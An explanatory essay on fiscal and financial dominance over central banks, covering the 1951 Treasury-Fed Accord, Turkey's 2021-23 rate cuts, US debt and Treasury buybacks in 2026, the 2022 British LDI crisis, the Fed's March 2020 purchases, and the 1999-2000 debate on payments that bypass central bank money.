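### Which side gives way

In 1991 the American economist Eric Leeper classified monetary policy by how the central bank responds to inflation, and fiscal policy by how the government responds to debt. Monetary policy is active if the central bank raises its policy rate by more than any rise in inflation. When inflation goes from 2 to 3 percent, an active central bank raises its rate by more than one point, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. A passive one does less. Fiscal policy is passive if the government responds to a rise in debt by raising taxes or cutting spending enough to pay at least the interest on it, and active if it does not. The terms are confusing because an active fiscal policy can mean ignoring the debt completely.

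| | Government adjusts its budget to the debt (passive) | Government does not adjust (active) |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank raises rates by more than inflation (active) | The central bank controls inflation and the debt stays manageable | The debt grows without limit until one side gives way |
| Central bank raises rates by less (passive) | Nothing pins inflation down, so it can drift with expectations | Fiscal dominance: inflation reduces the debt to what future budgets will cover |

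The top left cell is the textbook picture of an independent central bank. It requires the government to cooperate by continuing to pay for the consequences of high interest rates. Andolfatto (2021), in *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?*, argues that without support from the budget, the central bank may be unable to determine inflation in the long run.

The situation in the top right cell cannot last. Economists compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. The government and the central bank each want the other to change its policy. A central bank can strengthen its position with a law that guarantees its independence, or with a reputation for stubbornness. Governments strengthen theirs, usually without meaning to, by promising pensions and health care that later parliaments don't dare to cut.

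The central bank's ability to act quickly works against it. Its committee can cut the policy rate in an afternoon, while a legislature may need months to pass a budget. If a bond auction goes badly, everyone knows that only the central bank can respond by the next day.

Fiscal dominance is also hard to recognise from outside. The same low policy rate can reflect weak inflation, an honest mistake or fear for the government's finances. Telling these apart would require knowing what rate the central bank would have chosen if the government owed little, which cannot be observed. The clearest case is one in which the central bank announced what it was doing.

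### The American yield cap, 1942 to 1951

In April 1942, four months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Fed formally committed to holding the yield on short-term Treasury bills at 3/8 percent. It did so at the request of the US Treasury, the finance ministry, according to Romero's *The Treasury-Fed Accord*. The arrangement also capped long-term bond yields at 2.5 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's timeline, *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951*.

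Since the Fed guaranteed the prices of both short- and long-term debt, an investor could earn the higher yield on long-term bonds without the usual risk of a fall in price. Investors therefore sold their short-term debt and kept the long-term debt. By 1947 a bank with $1 million to invest could earn $3,750 a year on three-month bills or $8,750 on one-year certificates that were just as easy to sell. Banks chose the certificates, and the Fed ended up owning almost all the bills. Between August 1947 and October 1948 the Treasury agreed to let short-term rates rise, but neither it nor the Fed questioned the 2.5 percent ceiling on long-term bond yields.

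The cap did what the Treasury wanted. It held for nine years, longer than any of the defences in 2011 to 2024, and let the government finance a world war at low yields. But it also led to inflation. When wartime price controls ended, consumer prices rose 17.6 percent between June 1946 and June 1947, and someone with a 2.5 percent bond lost about 13 percent of its purchasing power that year. Government debt held outside the state's own accounts fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to about 65 percent in 1951 because of inflation, economic growth and budget surpluses in several of those years.

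The Korean War, which began in June 1950, ended the arrangement. Prices jumped as households and firms stocked up. Fed officials wanted to raise rates, but President Truman wanted to keep borrowing cheap for as long as the war lasted. According to Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?*, inflation was above 8 percent while the two sides argued.

On 31 January 1951 Truman called the Fed's whole rate-setting committee to the White House. His staff then falsely told the press that the committee had promised to support the bond market throughout the emergency. Marriner Eccles, a former chairman who still sat on the Fed's board, made the disagreement public by giving newspapers the Fed's record of the meeting. That February the Fed told the Treasury that it would not go on supporting the bond market as before.

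Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* describes what followed. The deteriorating bond market pushed the Treasury secretary, John Snyder, into negotiating. When he went into hospital for a cataract operation, he left the talks to his assistant, William McChesney Martin. The two institutions announced an ambiguously worded accord in March 1951. The Treasury offered owners of long-term bonds a swap into new ones that paid 2.75 percent but could not be sold in the market, so the Fed would have fewer bonds to buy. In return, the Fed agreed to support bond prices for a short while. The White House also forced out the Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, and replaced him with Martin, who ran the Fed until 1970 and turned out to care more about stable prices than about cheap borrowing.

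The Fed's legal powers hardly changed between 1942 and 1951. It regained effective control by refusing to keep buying government bonds, since the Treasury had no other way to hold the ceiling on their yields. Falling market prices helped the Fed in 1951 because the Treasury needed bond prices to stay up, whereas in 1992 they worked against the Bank of England.

The Fed was also lucky. Influential members of Congress, among them Senator Paul Douglas, took its side, and Truman's government paid for much of the Korean War with taxes. The federal budget was in surplus in the fiscal year that ended in June 1951. In Leeper's terms, fiscal policy was already largely passive, so the Fed could become active without the debt growing out of control.

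### Turkey, 2021 to 2023: debt or command?

Turkey's central bank also kept interest rates far too low for its inflation rate, though the government's debt was small. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had long argued that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. He dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years. He fired the last, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the policy rate to 19 percent. Ağbal's successor began cutting the rate that September.

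| Month | Policy rate | Inflation over the past year | Lira per dollar at month end |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 19 percent | 19 percent | 8.3 |
| December 2021 | 14 percent | 36 percent | 13.3 |
| October 2022 | 10.5 percent | 86 percent | 18.6 |
| May 2023 | 8.5 percent | 40 percent | 20.7 |
| December 2023 | 42.5 percent | 65 percent | 29.5 |
| May 2024 | 50 percent | 75 percent | 32.2 |

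The December 2021 figure does not show the panic during that month. On 20 December a dollar briefly cost more than 18 lira, and Erdoğan announced that the state would insure savers against further falls in the lira. A saver who put 1,000 lira into one of the new accounts for three months at an annual rate of 16 percent would earn 40 lira in interest. If the dollar rose by 15 percent, the state would pay a further 110 lira to match the gain from holding dollars. The lira recovered sharply that night, but the state had in effect taken on a large debt that grew whenever the lira fell. The central bank reported a loss of 818 billion lira (about $25 billion) for 2023, mainly because of these accounts.

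The authorities also pressed banks to hold more government bonds. By the end of 2022 the government could borrow for ten years at around 10 percent while inflation was 64 percent. Economists call it financial repression when rules steer savings into government debt at rates below what lenders would freely accept. This looks like fiscal dominance, and government debt did fall, from about 40 percent of GDP at the end of 2021 to about 30 percent two years later.

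Yet there are good reasons to attribute the rate cuts to political command. A debt of 40 percent of GDP was modest by international standards, and the budget deficit in 2022 was only about 1 percent of GDP, so the debt did not force the central bank to cut rates. More than half of the central government's debt was in foreign currency or tied to it, so each fall in the lira increased the debt burden. This made inflation a poor way to erode the debt.

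After winning the May 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed a new finance minister and a new central bank governor and let them reverse the policy. The central bank raised its interest rate from 8.5 to 42.5 percent in about six months, even as the budget was getting worse. The government was paying for election promises and for rebuilding after the February earthquakes, and the deficit reached about 5 percent of GDP. Under fiscal dominance, a larger deficit should have made it harder to raise rates, but Turkey's rates rose sharply because the president had changed his mind.

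Political command and fiscal dominance need different remedies. A president can end political command in a week by giving up the theory behind it. Fiscal dominance would continue even if the president, the governor and the theory all changed, because the next government would inherit the same interest bill. But political command can lead to fiscal dominance. By 2023, the deposit guarantee had created a fiscal problem that the Turkish state didn't have when the experiment began.

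Inflation did not return to its earlier level when the central bank regained its freedom, and it was still 75 percent a year after the election.

### The American debt in 2026

Gross American government debt, which includes what parts of the government owe one another, is now above $40 trillion. The part owned by investors and the Fed is about 100 percent of GDP. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh is actually managing U.S. debt costs not inflation* (Ma, 2026) reports that interest cost more than $1 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, more than defence. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a deficit of about $2 trillion for the first 11 months of that year, according to *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months* (Revell, 2026). Interest therefore accounted for about half of the deficit. The other half was a primary deficit of around 3 percent of GDP, while unemployment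 was 4.1 percent.

The government was paying a little over $1 trillion of interest on a debt the size of GDP, an average interest rate (r) of slightly more than 3 percent. With inflation high, nominal GDP was growing at a rate (g) of perhaps 6 percent, so r was still comfortably below g. But ten-year yields were close to 5 percent in the autumn, and the average rate moves towards that figure as old bonds mature and are replaced. If the Fed brought inflation back to 2 percent, g might drop to around 4 percent and r could overtake it, which would make the debt harder to stabilise relative to GDP.

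The Treasury is constantly refinancing its debt. *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster* (McMaster, 2026) reports that the Treasury offered $125 billion of securities in November, about $97 billion of it to replace maturing notes and bonds. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Marketable Borrowing Estimates* (2026) puts net new borrowing at $618 billion for the last three months of the year. Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026) gives $742 billion for the quarter before and a forecast of $800 billion for the quarter after. Net new borrowing over the nine months therefore comes to $2.16 trillion, though some of it pays for changes in the government's cash balance.

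### The Treasury buys its own bonds

On Tuesday 18 August 2026, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached 5.34 percent, the highest in 19 years. The next day the Treasury said it would buy back more of its own long-term bonds, and the yield fell as low as 5.187 percent, according to The Standard's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent doubles US long bond buybacks*. The Treasury raised the maximum for each purchase from $2 billion to at least $4 billion, according to its *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks* (2026). Its stated aim was to make the bonds easier to trade.

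These sums are small. The U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026) lists seven purchases of ordinary long-term bonds between 10 September and 4 November, with limits that add up to at least $30 billion. Over the summer, the Treasury's net borrowing reached that amount about every four days. The Treasury pays for the buybacks from its cash balance and by issuing short-term bills, so they shorten the average maturity of the debt without reducing the total.

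Treasury bills mature within a year, so their cost closely follows the Fed's policy rate. Replacing long-term bonds with bills therefore also makes the government's interest costs more sensitive to the Fed's next decision, and gives the government a larger stake in it.

Bondholders were less eager to sell by late autumn. On 17 November the Treasury sought up to $6 billion of long-term bonds but bought only $1.18 billion, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds* (2026) reports. Investors offered only $4.5 billion, compared with at least $10.5 billion at each of the seven earlier purchases. This may be good news for the Treasury, since investors who keep their bonds don't push the price down. It also means the programme can do little when nobody wants to sell at the Treasury's price.

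### How Japan borrowed against its American bonds

The yen intervention of late July followed a similar pattern. Japan needed dollars to buy yen and support the currency. It is the largest foreign owner of US government debt, and the obvious way to raise dollars was to sell some of that debt. Selling would have pushed up American yields at a bad moment.

*The Treasury's recent moves in the bond and currency markets* (Ma, 2026) describes how the two governments avoided this. Japan borrowed dollars from the Fed, pledging its Treasury bonds as security, through a little-known standing facility, which lends automatically on terms announced in advance. The United States sold euros for yen, so it did not have to sell dollar assets either. The two countries had not acted together to strengthen the yen in three decades.

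The loan let Japan use its foreign reserves without selling them. But Japan has to repay the dollars or keep renewing the loan, so it may only have postponed a sale of bonds. The episode also shows that a country that owns more than a trillion dollars of another government's debt may be unable to sell much of it quickly without annoying that government.

Deutsche Bank's head of currency research, George Saravelos, called the buybacks and the encouragement to use the Fed's facility "soft-form financial repression". He expected the pressure to fall on the dollar instead, because foreign investors who can't get a lower price for American bonds will want a cheaper dollar before they buy them. Japan's yield cap had weakened the yen in much the same way. The dollar fell between the Fed's July and September meetings. The Fed's September minutes attribute this to better growth abroad and a narrower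 gap between American and foreign interest rates, and say that the yen intervention contributed directly. They don't mention repression, and a seven-week fall with so many causes can't show whether Saravelos was right.

### Does the Fed follow the debt?

These were the Treasury's decisions. It is harder to tell whether fiscal dominance has reached the Fed. Donald Trump has pressed for lower rates throughout, but in September the Fed raised its rate for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, it left the rate unchanged. Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump has tried to dismiss, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted a second rise. Such a pairing is rare, as *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*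 (Gioino, 2026) points out. According to *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026), the minutes called the decision "a close call".

Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Fed chair Kevin Warsh and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent are both trying to keep long-term yields manageable because the debt is so precarious, Ma reported in November. Brooks suspects the two have an unspoken accord, and he thinks whether Warsh is tough or soft on inflation is the wrong question. Warsh had called for a new Treasury–Fed accord in 2025, before he took the job.

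The September rise can fit this view. A higher policy rate immediately makes it more expensive for the government to borrow through bills, but it can also lower long-term yields if it persuades investors that inflation will fall. Pringle (2026) recalls in *'The bond market has taken down more governments than howitzers'* that long-term yields rose in June when the Fed talked tough and did nothing. The headline adapts a remark Bessent made that month while explaining why the president would leave the Fed alone. So on Brooks's account, the Fed raised its rate in September to calm the bond market, and held it in October because the ten-year yield had slipped back below 5 percent.

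This account would have fitted almost any decision, because both a rise and a hold can be read as concern about yields. Ordinary inflation-fighting explains the rise just as well, since inflation was 3.8 percent and the economy was growing fast, but it explains the hold less well. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, said that inflation was too high, that it had exceeded the target for close to six years, and that he was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight. He then said that the committee wanted more information.

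Leeper's test supports Brooks better than any speech does. In August 2025 inflation was about 2.7 percent and the policy rate was 4.25 to 4.5 percent. A year later inflation was 1.1 points higher, and even after the September rise the policy rate was half a point lower. An active central bank would have raised the rate by more than a point. By that measure American monetary policy was passive over the year. The government, running a $2 trillion deficit, was not adjusting its budget to the debt either. That combination puts the United States in the bottom right cell of Leeper's table.

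But a year is a short time for that test, and Fed staff attributed most of the increase in inflation to tariffs, energy and technology prices. Central banks often tolerate such increases because they expect them to pass. Two other facts in the September minutes count against fiscal dominance. Investors' long-run inflation expectations had stayed consistent with the 2 percent target, and they would probably have risen if investors believed the Fed would let inflation reduce the debt. The Fed had also paused the bond purchases it resumed in December 2025, whereas a central bank that was financing the government would more likely have continued them.

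### Who sets the government's borrowing costs?

In *Treasury Buybacks*, published by the Levy Economics Institute twelve days before the September rise, the economists Yeva Nersisyan and Randall Wray argue that yields are high because the Fed has kept its rate high for longer than investors expected, not because the bond market is punishing the government. They say that if the Treasury sold only short-term bills, everyone would see that the Fed sets the government's borrowing costs, but auctioning long-term bonds as well gives the impression that the market sets them. They call the August buybacks a "desperate response" to the Fed's policy, and note that yields rose afterwards.

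Their account is largely right about what moves yields, since long-term yields mostly follow expected policy rates. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's November *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* attributed the increase in yields since August partly to the Fed's rate rise and projections, but also to stronger economic activity, the borrowing that goes with it, and disruptions to energy supply. The Fed's minutes also mention rising term premiums, which expected policy rates do not explain.

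The years from 1942 to 1951 support Nersisyan and Wray's larger point that a central bank willing to buy without limit can hold its government's long-term yields wherever it likes, whatever bond investors do. But once wartime price controls had ended, the Fed could hold yields at 2.5 percent or fight inflation, but not both. So a government that borrows in its own currency never has to give in to bond investors, provided its central bank will accept the inflation. Brooks is worried about that condition.

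The disagreement is therefore about what causes inflation and what cures it. If inflation in 2026 comes from oil, tariffs and shortages, as the Fed's staff mostly believe, a lower policy rate would save the government a lot of money and might do limited harm. If it comes from an overheated economy with a large deficit, low rates would make it worse. Evidence for the second view has been growing. According to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026), a vast majority of the committee worried in October that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said in November that price rises were spreading to more goods and services.

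### The December decision

The Fed's next rate decision is due on 9 December 2026 (Venema, Dittman et al., 2026, *December Fed Meeting*). In October, nearly all officials expected to raise the rate by a quarter of a point in December, and by mid-November investors put the odds at almost 95 percent. Waller wants half a point. If it fed through to the whole debt, a quarter-point rise would eventually cost the government about $80 billion a year, and a half-point rise would cost about $160 billion.

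A quarter-point rise would reveal little, because both readings now predict it. A more useful test would be a fall in long-term yields while inflation stayed well above target, which could happen if something else frightened investors into buying government bonds for safety. The Fed would then stop raising its rate if it follows yields, and keep raising it if it follows inflation. In October, France's political troubles lowered American yields in this way while inflation was rising. The Fed waited, but by such a narrow margin that one meeting proves very little.

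## Rescues a central bank cannot refuse

Private debt can also constrain a central bank. A rise in interest rates lowers bond prices and makes borrowing more expensive, so it hurts investors who have bought bonds with borrowed money. If enough of them would fail and cause others to fail, fear of a financial crisis may force the central bank to buy bonds, cut rates or put off a rise needed to control inflation. Economists call this financial dominance.

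In *Financial Dominance*, a lecture at Italy's central bank, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2016) adds that "being weak is your strength" for banks that expect the authorities to load losses onto them. These banks have a reason to keep their own capital low, because nobody can safely impose losses on a bank that is close to collapse.

### How an expected rescue makes the next one more likely

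Lenders respond first. Suppose a lender thinks a fund has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and that it would lose half its money if the fund failed. The lender needs about 1 percentage point of extra interest to cover that risk. If it believes the central bank would step in nine times out of ten, 0.1 of a point is enough, and the fund will probably borrow more at that lower rate.

The fund's managers can reason the same way. Leverage is the value of a fund's assets divided by its own money. At a leverage of 3, a fund has borrowed two thirds of what it holds, and a one-third fall in prices wipes out its own money. Managers who fear a 30 percent fall might limit leverage to 3. If they expect the central bank to start buying before prices have fallen 15 percent, a leverage of 6 looks just as safe.

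But the second fund is much more fragile. After a fall in prices, a fund that wants to return to its old leverage has to sell:

share of holdings sold = fall in price × (leverage − 1)

The table applies this to a 30-year bond that pays 3.7 percent and starts at face value.

| Leverage | Fall in price that wipes out the fund | Share it must sell after a 5 percent fall | Rise in yield that wipes it out |
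|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 5 percent | about 4.6 points |
| 3 | 33 percent | 10 percent | about 2.4 points |
| 6 | 17 percent | 25 percent | about 1 point |

If the typical fund has a leverage of 3, long-term yields can rise by more than two points before funds start to fail. At a leverage of 6, a rise of one point is enough to make some fail. A central bank that needs higher yields to bring down inflation can then let them rise less than half as far before funds start to fail. Lenders can see this, so they become more confident of a rescue and lend at even lower rates.

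Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points out that central banks' openness strengthens this loop. They explain their plans because that helps them move bond yields. But the more predictable they are, the less risk traders measure and the more they borrow. He expects AI traders to be able to set such traps, which officials would recognise only afterwards.

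### Britain, September 2022

British pension schemes have to pay pensions for decades to come. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover the same pensions. Many schemes protected themselves by buying long-term British government bonds, called gilts, which gain value when rates fall. To keep money for shares, they bought part of their gilts with borrowed money, through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Cunliffe (2022), writing to Parliament as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, put the total invested in such strategies at more than £1 trillion.

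His letter illustrates the danger with a leverage of 2 and a 30 percent fall in gilt prices. Suppose a fund holds £200 million of gilts and has borrowed £100 million, with half the gilts as security for the loan. After the fall, that security is worth £70 million, so the lender demands another £30 million, which is known as a margin call. The fund can meet it from its other gilts, but its own money has shrunk from £100 million to £40 million, and its leverage has risen to 3.5. To get back to 2, it must either collect £30 million from its pension schemes or sell £60 million of gilts. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further and lenders make new margin calls.

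On 22 September 2022, with inflation at about 10 percent, the Bank's rate-setting committee raised the policy rate to 2.25 percent. It also voted that, from the week of 3 October, the Bank would start selling gilts it had bought in earlier years. The next day Liz Truss's new government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Within three trading days the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points, enough to cut the price of the bond in the table by about a fifth.

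By Monday 26 September fund managers were warning the Bank of at least £50 billion of forced sales, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday evening several said their funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning.

The pension schemes' finances were improving. In his speech *Thirteen days in October*, Hauser (2022), then the Bank's head of markets, cites an index of British schemes for the first nine months of 2022. Their assets fell by 20 percent, but the value of the pensions they owed fell by 36 percent, so their combined surplus nearly tripled. The schemes could afford to refill the LDI funds but could not move the money in time, particularly where one fund served many small schemes.

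The Bank would have preferred to lend, but the LDI funds needed to reduce their debt and had little left to pledge as collateral. So on Wednesday 28 September, days before it was due to start selling gilts, the Bank began buying them.

The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day until 14 October, or £65 billion in all. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bank kept the offer unattractive by setting a secret minimum yield for each auction and rejecting anyone who wanted a higher price, so that it bought mostly from desperate sellers. In the first six auctions it bought only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion that sellers offered.

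In the final week the Bank doubled the daily limit and began buying gilts whose payments rise with inflation, for which there were almost no other buyers. OMFIF's *Central banks struggle to reduce bloated balance sheets* (2022) suggested the Bank might extend its deadline. The governor, Andrew Bailey, publicly insisted on 11 October that it would not, and sales by LDI funds picked up. The Bank stopped on 14 October as planned, having bought £19.3 billion of gilts, three quarters of them in the final week.

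That was roughly $21 billion, close to what the Bank had spent defending the pound on 16 September 1992, but this time it could create the money it spent.

### The United States, March 2020

Frightened investors usually buy US government bonds, and in early March 2020 they did. The ten-year yield fell to a record low of 0.55 percent on 9 March. Over the next nine days it rose to 1.20 percent as investors tried to sell their bonds for cash. Fleming, Liu and colleagues (2022), mostly economists and traders at the New York Fed, say the sellers included foreign central banks, investment funds whose clients wanted their money back, and leveraged investors who had been betting on tiny price differences between bonds and futures. The dealers who normally buy from sellers and sell to buyers ran out of capacity to hold more bonds. Firms that trade automatically at high speed also pulled back.

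The Fed tried lending first, but the strains kept building. On 15 March it promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasury bonds. Its loans against securities reached $496 billion on 17 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Part 2* (2020), the monetary policy chapter of its June report to Congress. On 23 March the Fed dropped the $500 billion figure and promised to buy whatever amount was needed. Trading improved noticeably the next day and kept improving for weeks. At the peak the Fed bought about $75 billion of Treasury bonds a day, more than three times what the Bank of England would buy in its whole 2022 programme. By mid-June it had bought about $1.6 trillion, and its balance sheet had grown from $4.2 trillion in January to $7.2 trillion.

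This was not financial dominance in the strict sense, at least to begin with, because the pandemic justified easier policy anyway. The Fed cut its policy rate by 1.5 percentage points that month. It is harder to explain why the purchases went on after the market had recovered. Fleming and colleagues trace how the official reason changed. By September 2020 the Fed was also buying to keep financial conditions easy, and in December it tied the purchases to its goals for jobs and inflation. It began to slow them only in November 2021, when American consumer prices were rising by more than 6 percent a year.

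The British research institute NIESR (2024) makes a similar complaint about the Bank of England, which bought gilts until December 2021. NIESR contrasts that long programme with autumn 2022, when in its view the Bank really did act only as a buyer of last resort.

Some emergency measures also outlast the emergency. In July 2026, Japan borrowed dollars from a Fed facility that had opened as a temporary measure on 31 March 2020.

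### Strength, or power in one direction only?

One can read both episodes as proof of the central banks' strength. Nobody else could have created so much money so quickly, and in both cases the panic eased soon after the central bank committed to act. The Bank of England's exit best supports this view, because a central bank trapped by markets would have struggled to withdraw.

The Bank started its planned gilt sales on 1 November, four weeks late, and two days later its committee raised the policy rate to 3 percent. By 12 January 2023 it had sold everything it had bought in the emergency. The Bank of England (2023) reported a profit on those sales in a letter to the Treasury, which had promised to cover any loss.

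Bandera and Stevens (2024), in *Stable gilts and stable prices*, used an economic model to test whether the purchases had hindered the fight against inflation. They found no material effect, largely because the Bank held the gilts only briefly. They estimate that if the Bank had kept the gilts for a very long time, it would have had to raise the policy rate by a further 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to offset the purchases.

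The Bank met its deadline for ending the purchases, but it gave way on their size and on the kinds of gilt it would buy, and it left long-term gilts out of its regular sales until early 2023. The government also helped it stop. The prime minister dismissed her chancellor on the day the purchases ended, and his successor scrapped most of the tax cuts the following Monday. We don't know whether the Bank would have kept to the deadline in a second panic. Hauser says that by then its conversations with the funds had assured it that it could safely stop.

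Still, the Bank decided how much to pay, whom to help and when to leave, though it had much less choice about whether to help at all. According to Cunliffe's letter, officials expected that if they refused, the funds would default, their lenders would seize the gilts and sell them into a market with few buyers, and borrowing costs would jump for households and firms. The estimate of £50 billion in forced sales came from fund managers who stood to gain from a rescue, and the Bank had little time to check it. The Bank ended up buying well under half that amount, partly because its presence in the market gave the funds time to raise money elsewhere.

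Brunnermeier argues that a promise never to rescue anyone is not credible, because officials have to decide too fast to tell whether a firm is bankrupt or just short of cash. He notes that support followed both in 2008 and after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. American authorities did let the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapse in September 2008, but the panic that followed led to much larger rescues within weeks and has made it harder to believe that the authorities would refuse again.

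The second reading is right about the decision to step in, and the first is right about what came after. In March 2020 and September 2022, a central bank could stop a collapse by buying, but standing aside or continuing to sell would have done terrible damage. In Britain, stepping in set the Bank's plan back four weeks. It could have set the plan back much further if the crisis had lasted longer or the funds had not used the time to cut their debts.

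### Do rescues encourage more borrowing?

How often central banks face this choice depends partly on moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. The evidence is firmest for banks. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a research survey, cites a 2012 study by Dam and Koetter that found bailouts led German banks to take more risk. The survey adds that a rescue benefits a bank's lenders but may not benefit the shareholders, who control the bank. That suggests the effect works largely through cheap loans, as in the lender example above.

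In theory, borrowers could also exploit a rescuer on purpose. In a model in *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021), the central bank follows a known rule of rescuing whichever bank's rescue limits the total damage most cheaply. Two banks can both get richer at the central bank's expense by signing a debt contract with each other that changes which rescue is cheapest. *Kites and Quails* (2023) argues that large financial firms can achieve something similar by choosing investments that would suffer badly under a policy they don't want.

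Investors count on future help. Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025) estimate in *Whatever It Takes?* that when the Fed said in March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds, investors expected five times as much support for prices if conditions got worse as in the middle scenario. The Fed eventually bought only about $15 billion of these bonds, yet the announcement raised market values by about $1 trillion, according to Moreira in *Whatever It Takes*. Much of that increase reflected help that investors expected in a worse crisis, so the Fed would have caused heavy losses if the crisis had worsened and it had held back.

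High prices don't prove that anyone borrowed recklessly because of them. Fleming and colleagues report that the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, warned that investors might insure themselves less after the 2020 rescue. The economists Anna Kovner and Antoine Martin thought the danger was small, because nobody had planned for a pandemic and shocks of that size are rare. Their point about rarity looks weaker now, because Britain needed a rescue only two and a half years later.

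Yet the British funds don't seem to have been counting on a rescue. Before that September, the largest one-day rise in long-term gilt yields since 2000 had been 0.29 percentage points, and the funds' risk tests typically assumed a rise of at most one percentage point over a short period. Unlike Brunnermeier's banks, which stay weak on purpose, the funds had underestimated the danger. This didn't change the Bank's choice on 28 September, because a failing fund sells just as many gilts whether it misjudged the risk or gambled.

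A central bank can refuse a rescue only if borrowers can survive without it, and that depends on how much they borrowed in the years before. The Bank of England had limited influence over this borrowing because other British regulators supervised the pension schemes and the managers of LDI funds, and most of the funds were based abroad. In 2018 the Bank's financial stability committee checked whether the largest schemes could meet margin calls on their interest rate derivatives, but the largest rise in interest rates it considered was one percentage point.

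## Payments that bypass central bank money

The rescues of 2020 and 2022 worked because frightened sellers wanted the money central banks create. In 1999 two economists asked what would happen if people stopped needing central bank money.

### An army with only a signal corps

In *The Future of Monetary Policy*, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (1999) asked how the Fed could influence a $13.6 trillion American bond market when banks held less than $50 billion at the Fed. Tight policy might differ from loose policy only in that the Fed bought $1 billion of securities in a year instead of $5 billion, while a private firm might trade $1 billion in a single transaction. Friedman attributed the Fed's influence to banks' need for settlement balances, which he thought might fade over the next 25 years.

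New York's subway operator had been trying to persuade shops to accept its prepaid cards. As long as the operator paid the shops through a bank, nothing important would change. But shops might start using the card credit to pay their own suppliers. Those payments would take place on the operator's books, and no bank would need settlement balances to complete them.

Lending was also moving away from banks, whose share of the assets of American financial institutions had fallen from 51 percent in 1950 to 24 percent. Banks were already settling much of their business privately. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $95 million, only $5 million has to move. A private network called CHIPS offset its members' payments in this way throughout the day, and the members settled the balance through the Fed. Friedman could imagine them settling the balance privately too, using deposits at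 a commercial bank they all agreed on.

A central bank in that position could announce the interest rate it wanted, but could do nothing if markets ignored it.

Mervyn King, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further that August at Jackson Hole, the Fed's annual conference in Wyoming. In his speech, *Challenges for monetary policy new and old*, he imagined a shopper's computer selling a few of her shares or bonds the moment she bought something. The seller's computer would receive whatever mix of assets the seller preferred. Nobody would need money, so central banks would lose control of interest rates. King saw no obstacle in principle, but the system would need far more computing power than anyone had in 1999.

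### Two replies

Goodhart (2000) argued in *Can Central Banking Survive the IT Revolution?* that a central bank's power comes from the government behind it. If the market rate is 4 percent and the central bank wants 5, it can sell assets that earn 4 percent and offer 5 percent to anyone who will lend to it. On $1 trillion this loses $10 billion a year, which a central bank can bear for longer than any private firm. Traders know this, so the central bank can usually move the market rate just by announcing the rate it wants.

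The economist Kevin Dowd doubted that real governments would accept such losses. Goodhart replied that they could change the law instead. The American central banker Jerry Jordan suggested requiring everyone to pay taxes in central bank money. King agreed that a law could keep the central bank in business, but he wanted to distinguish a central bank that banks need from one that the law forces them to use. The distinction matters because the second kind keeps its chokepoint authority only while the government is willing and able to enforce the law.

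Woodford (2000), in *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money*, thought a central bank could manage without large losses or new laws. He was writing at New Zealand's central bank, which did not require banks to hold a minimum balance and steered its rate with a corridor. It lent overnight at 0.25 percentage points above its target and paid 0.25 points below it on deposits.

Suppose the target interest rate is 6 percent. A bank that is NZ$100 million short at the end of the day can borrow from the central bank at 6.25 percent, and a bank with NZ$100 million to spare can deposit it there at 5.75 percent. If the second bank instead lends to the first at 6 percent, each is about NZ$685 better off by morning.

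Earlier in the day, a bank doesn't know whether it will end up short. If it borrows an extra dollar in the market, it either avoids borrowing that dollar at 6.25 percent or deposits it at 5.75 percent. It goes on borrowing until

market rate = p × lending rate + (1 − p) × deposit rate

where p is the chance that it ends the day short. At a market rate of 6 percent, p is one half. If the market rate slipped to 5.85 percent, banks would want to borrow until p fell to 20 percent, and their extra demand would push the rate back up.

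| | Target of 6 percent | Target of 6.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank lends at | 6.25 percent | 6.75 percent |
| Central bank pays on deposits | 5.75 percent | 6.25 percent |
| Chance of ending short at which banks stop borrowing | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Each bank's gain from a NZ$100 million deal | NZ$685 | NZ$685 |

When the central bank raises its target, all the rates move together, so banks want the same balances as before and the central bank doesn't have to make its money scarcer. New Zealand's banks normally held only about NZ$20 million in these balances between them. Yet from March 1999 to the middle of 2000, the overnight rate equalled the target on all but 11 days, and it moved at once each of the five times the central bank raised the target.

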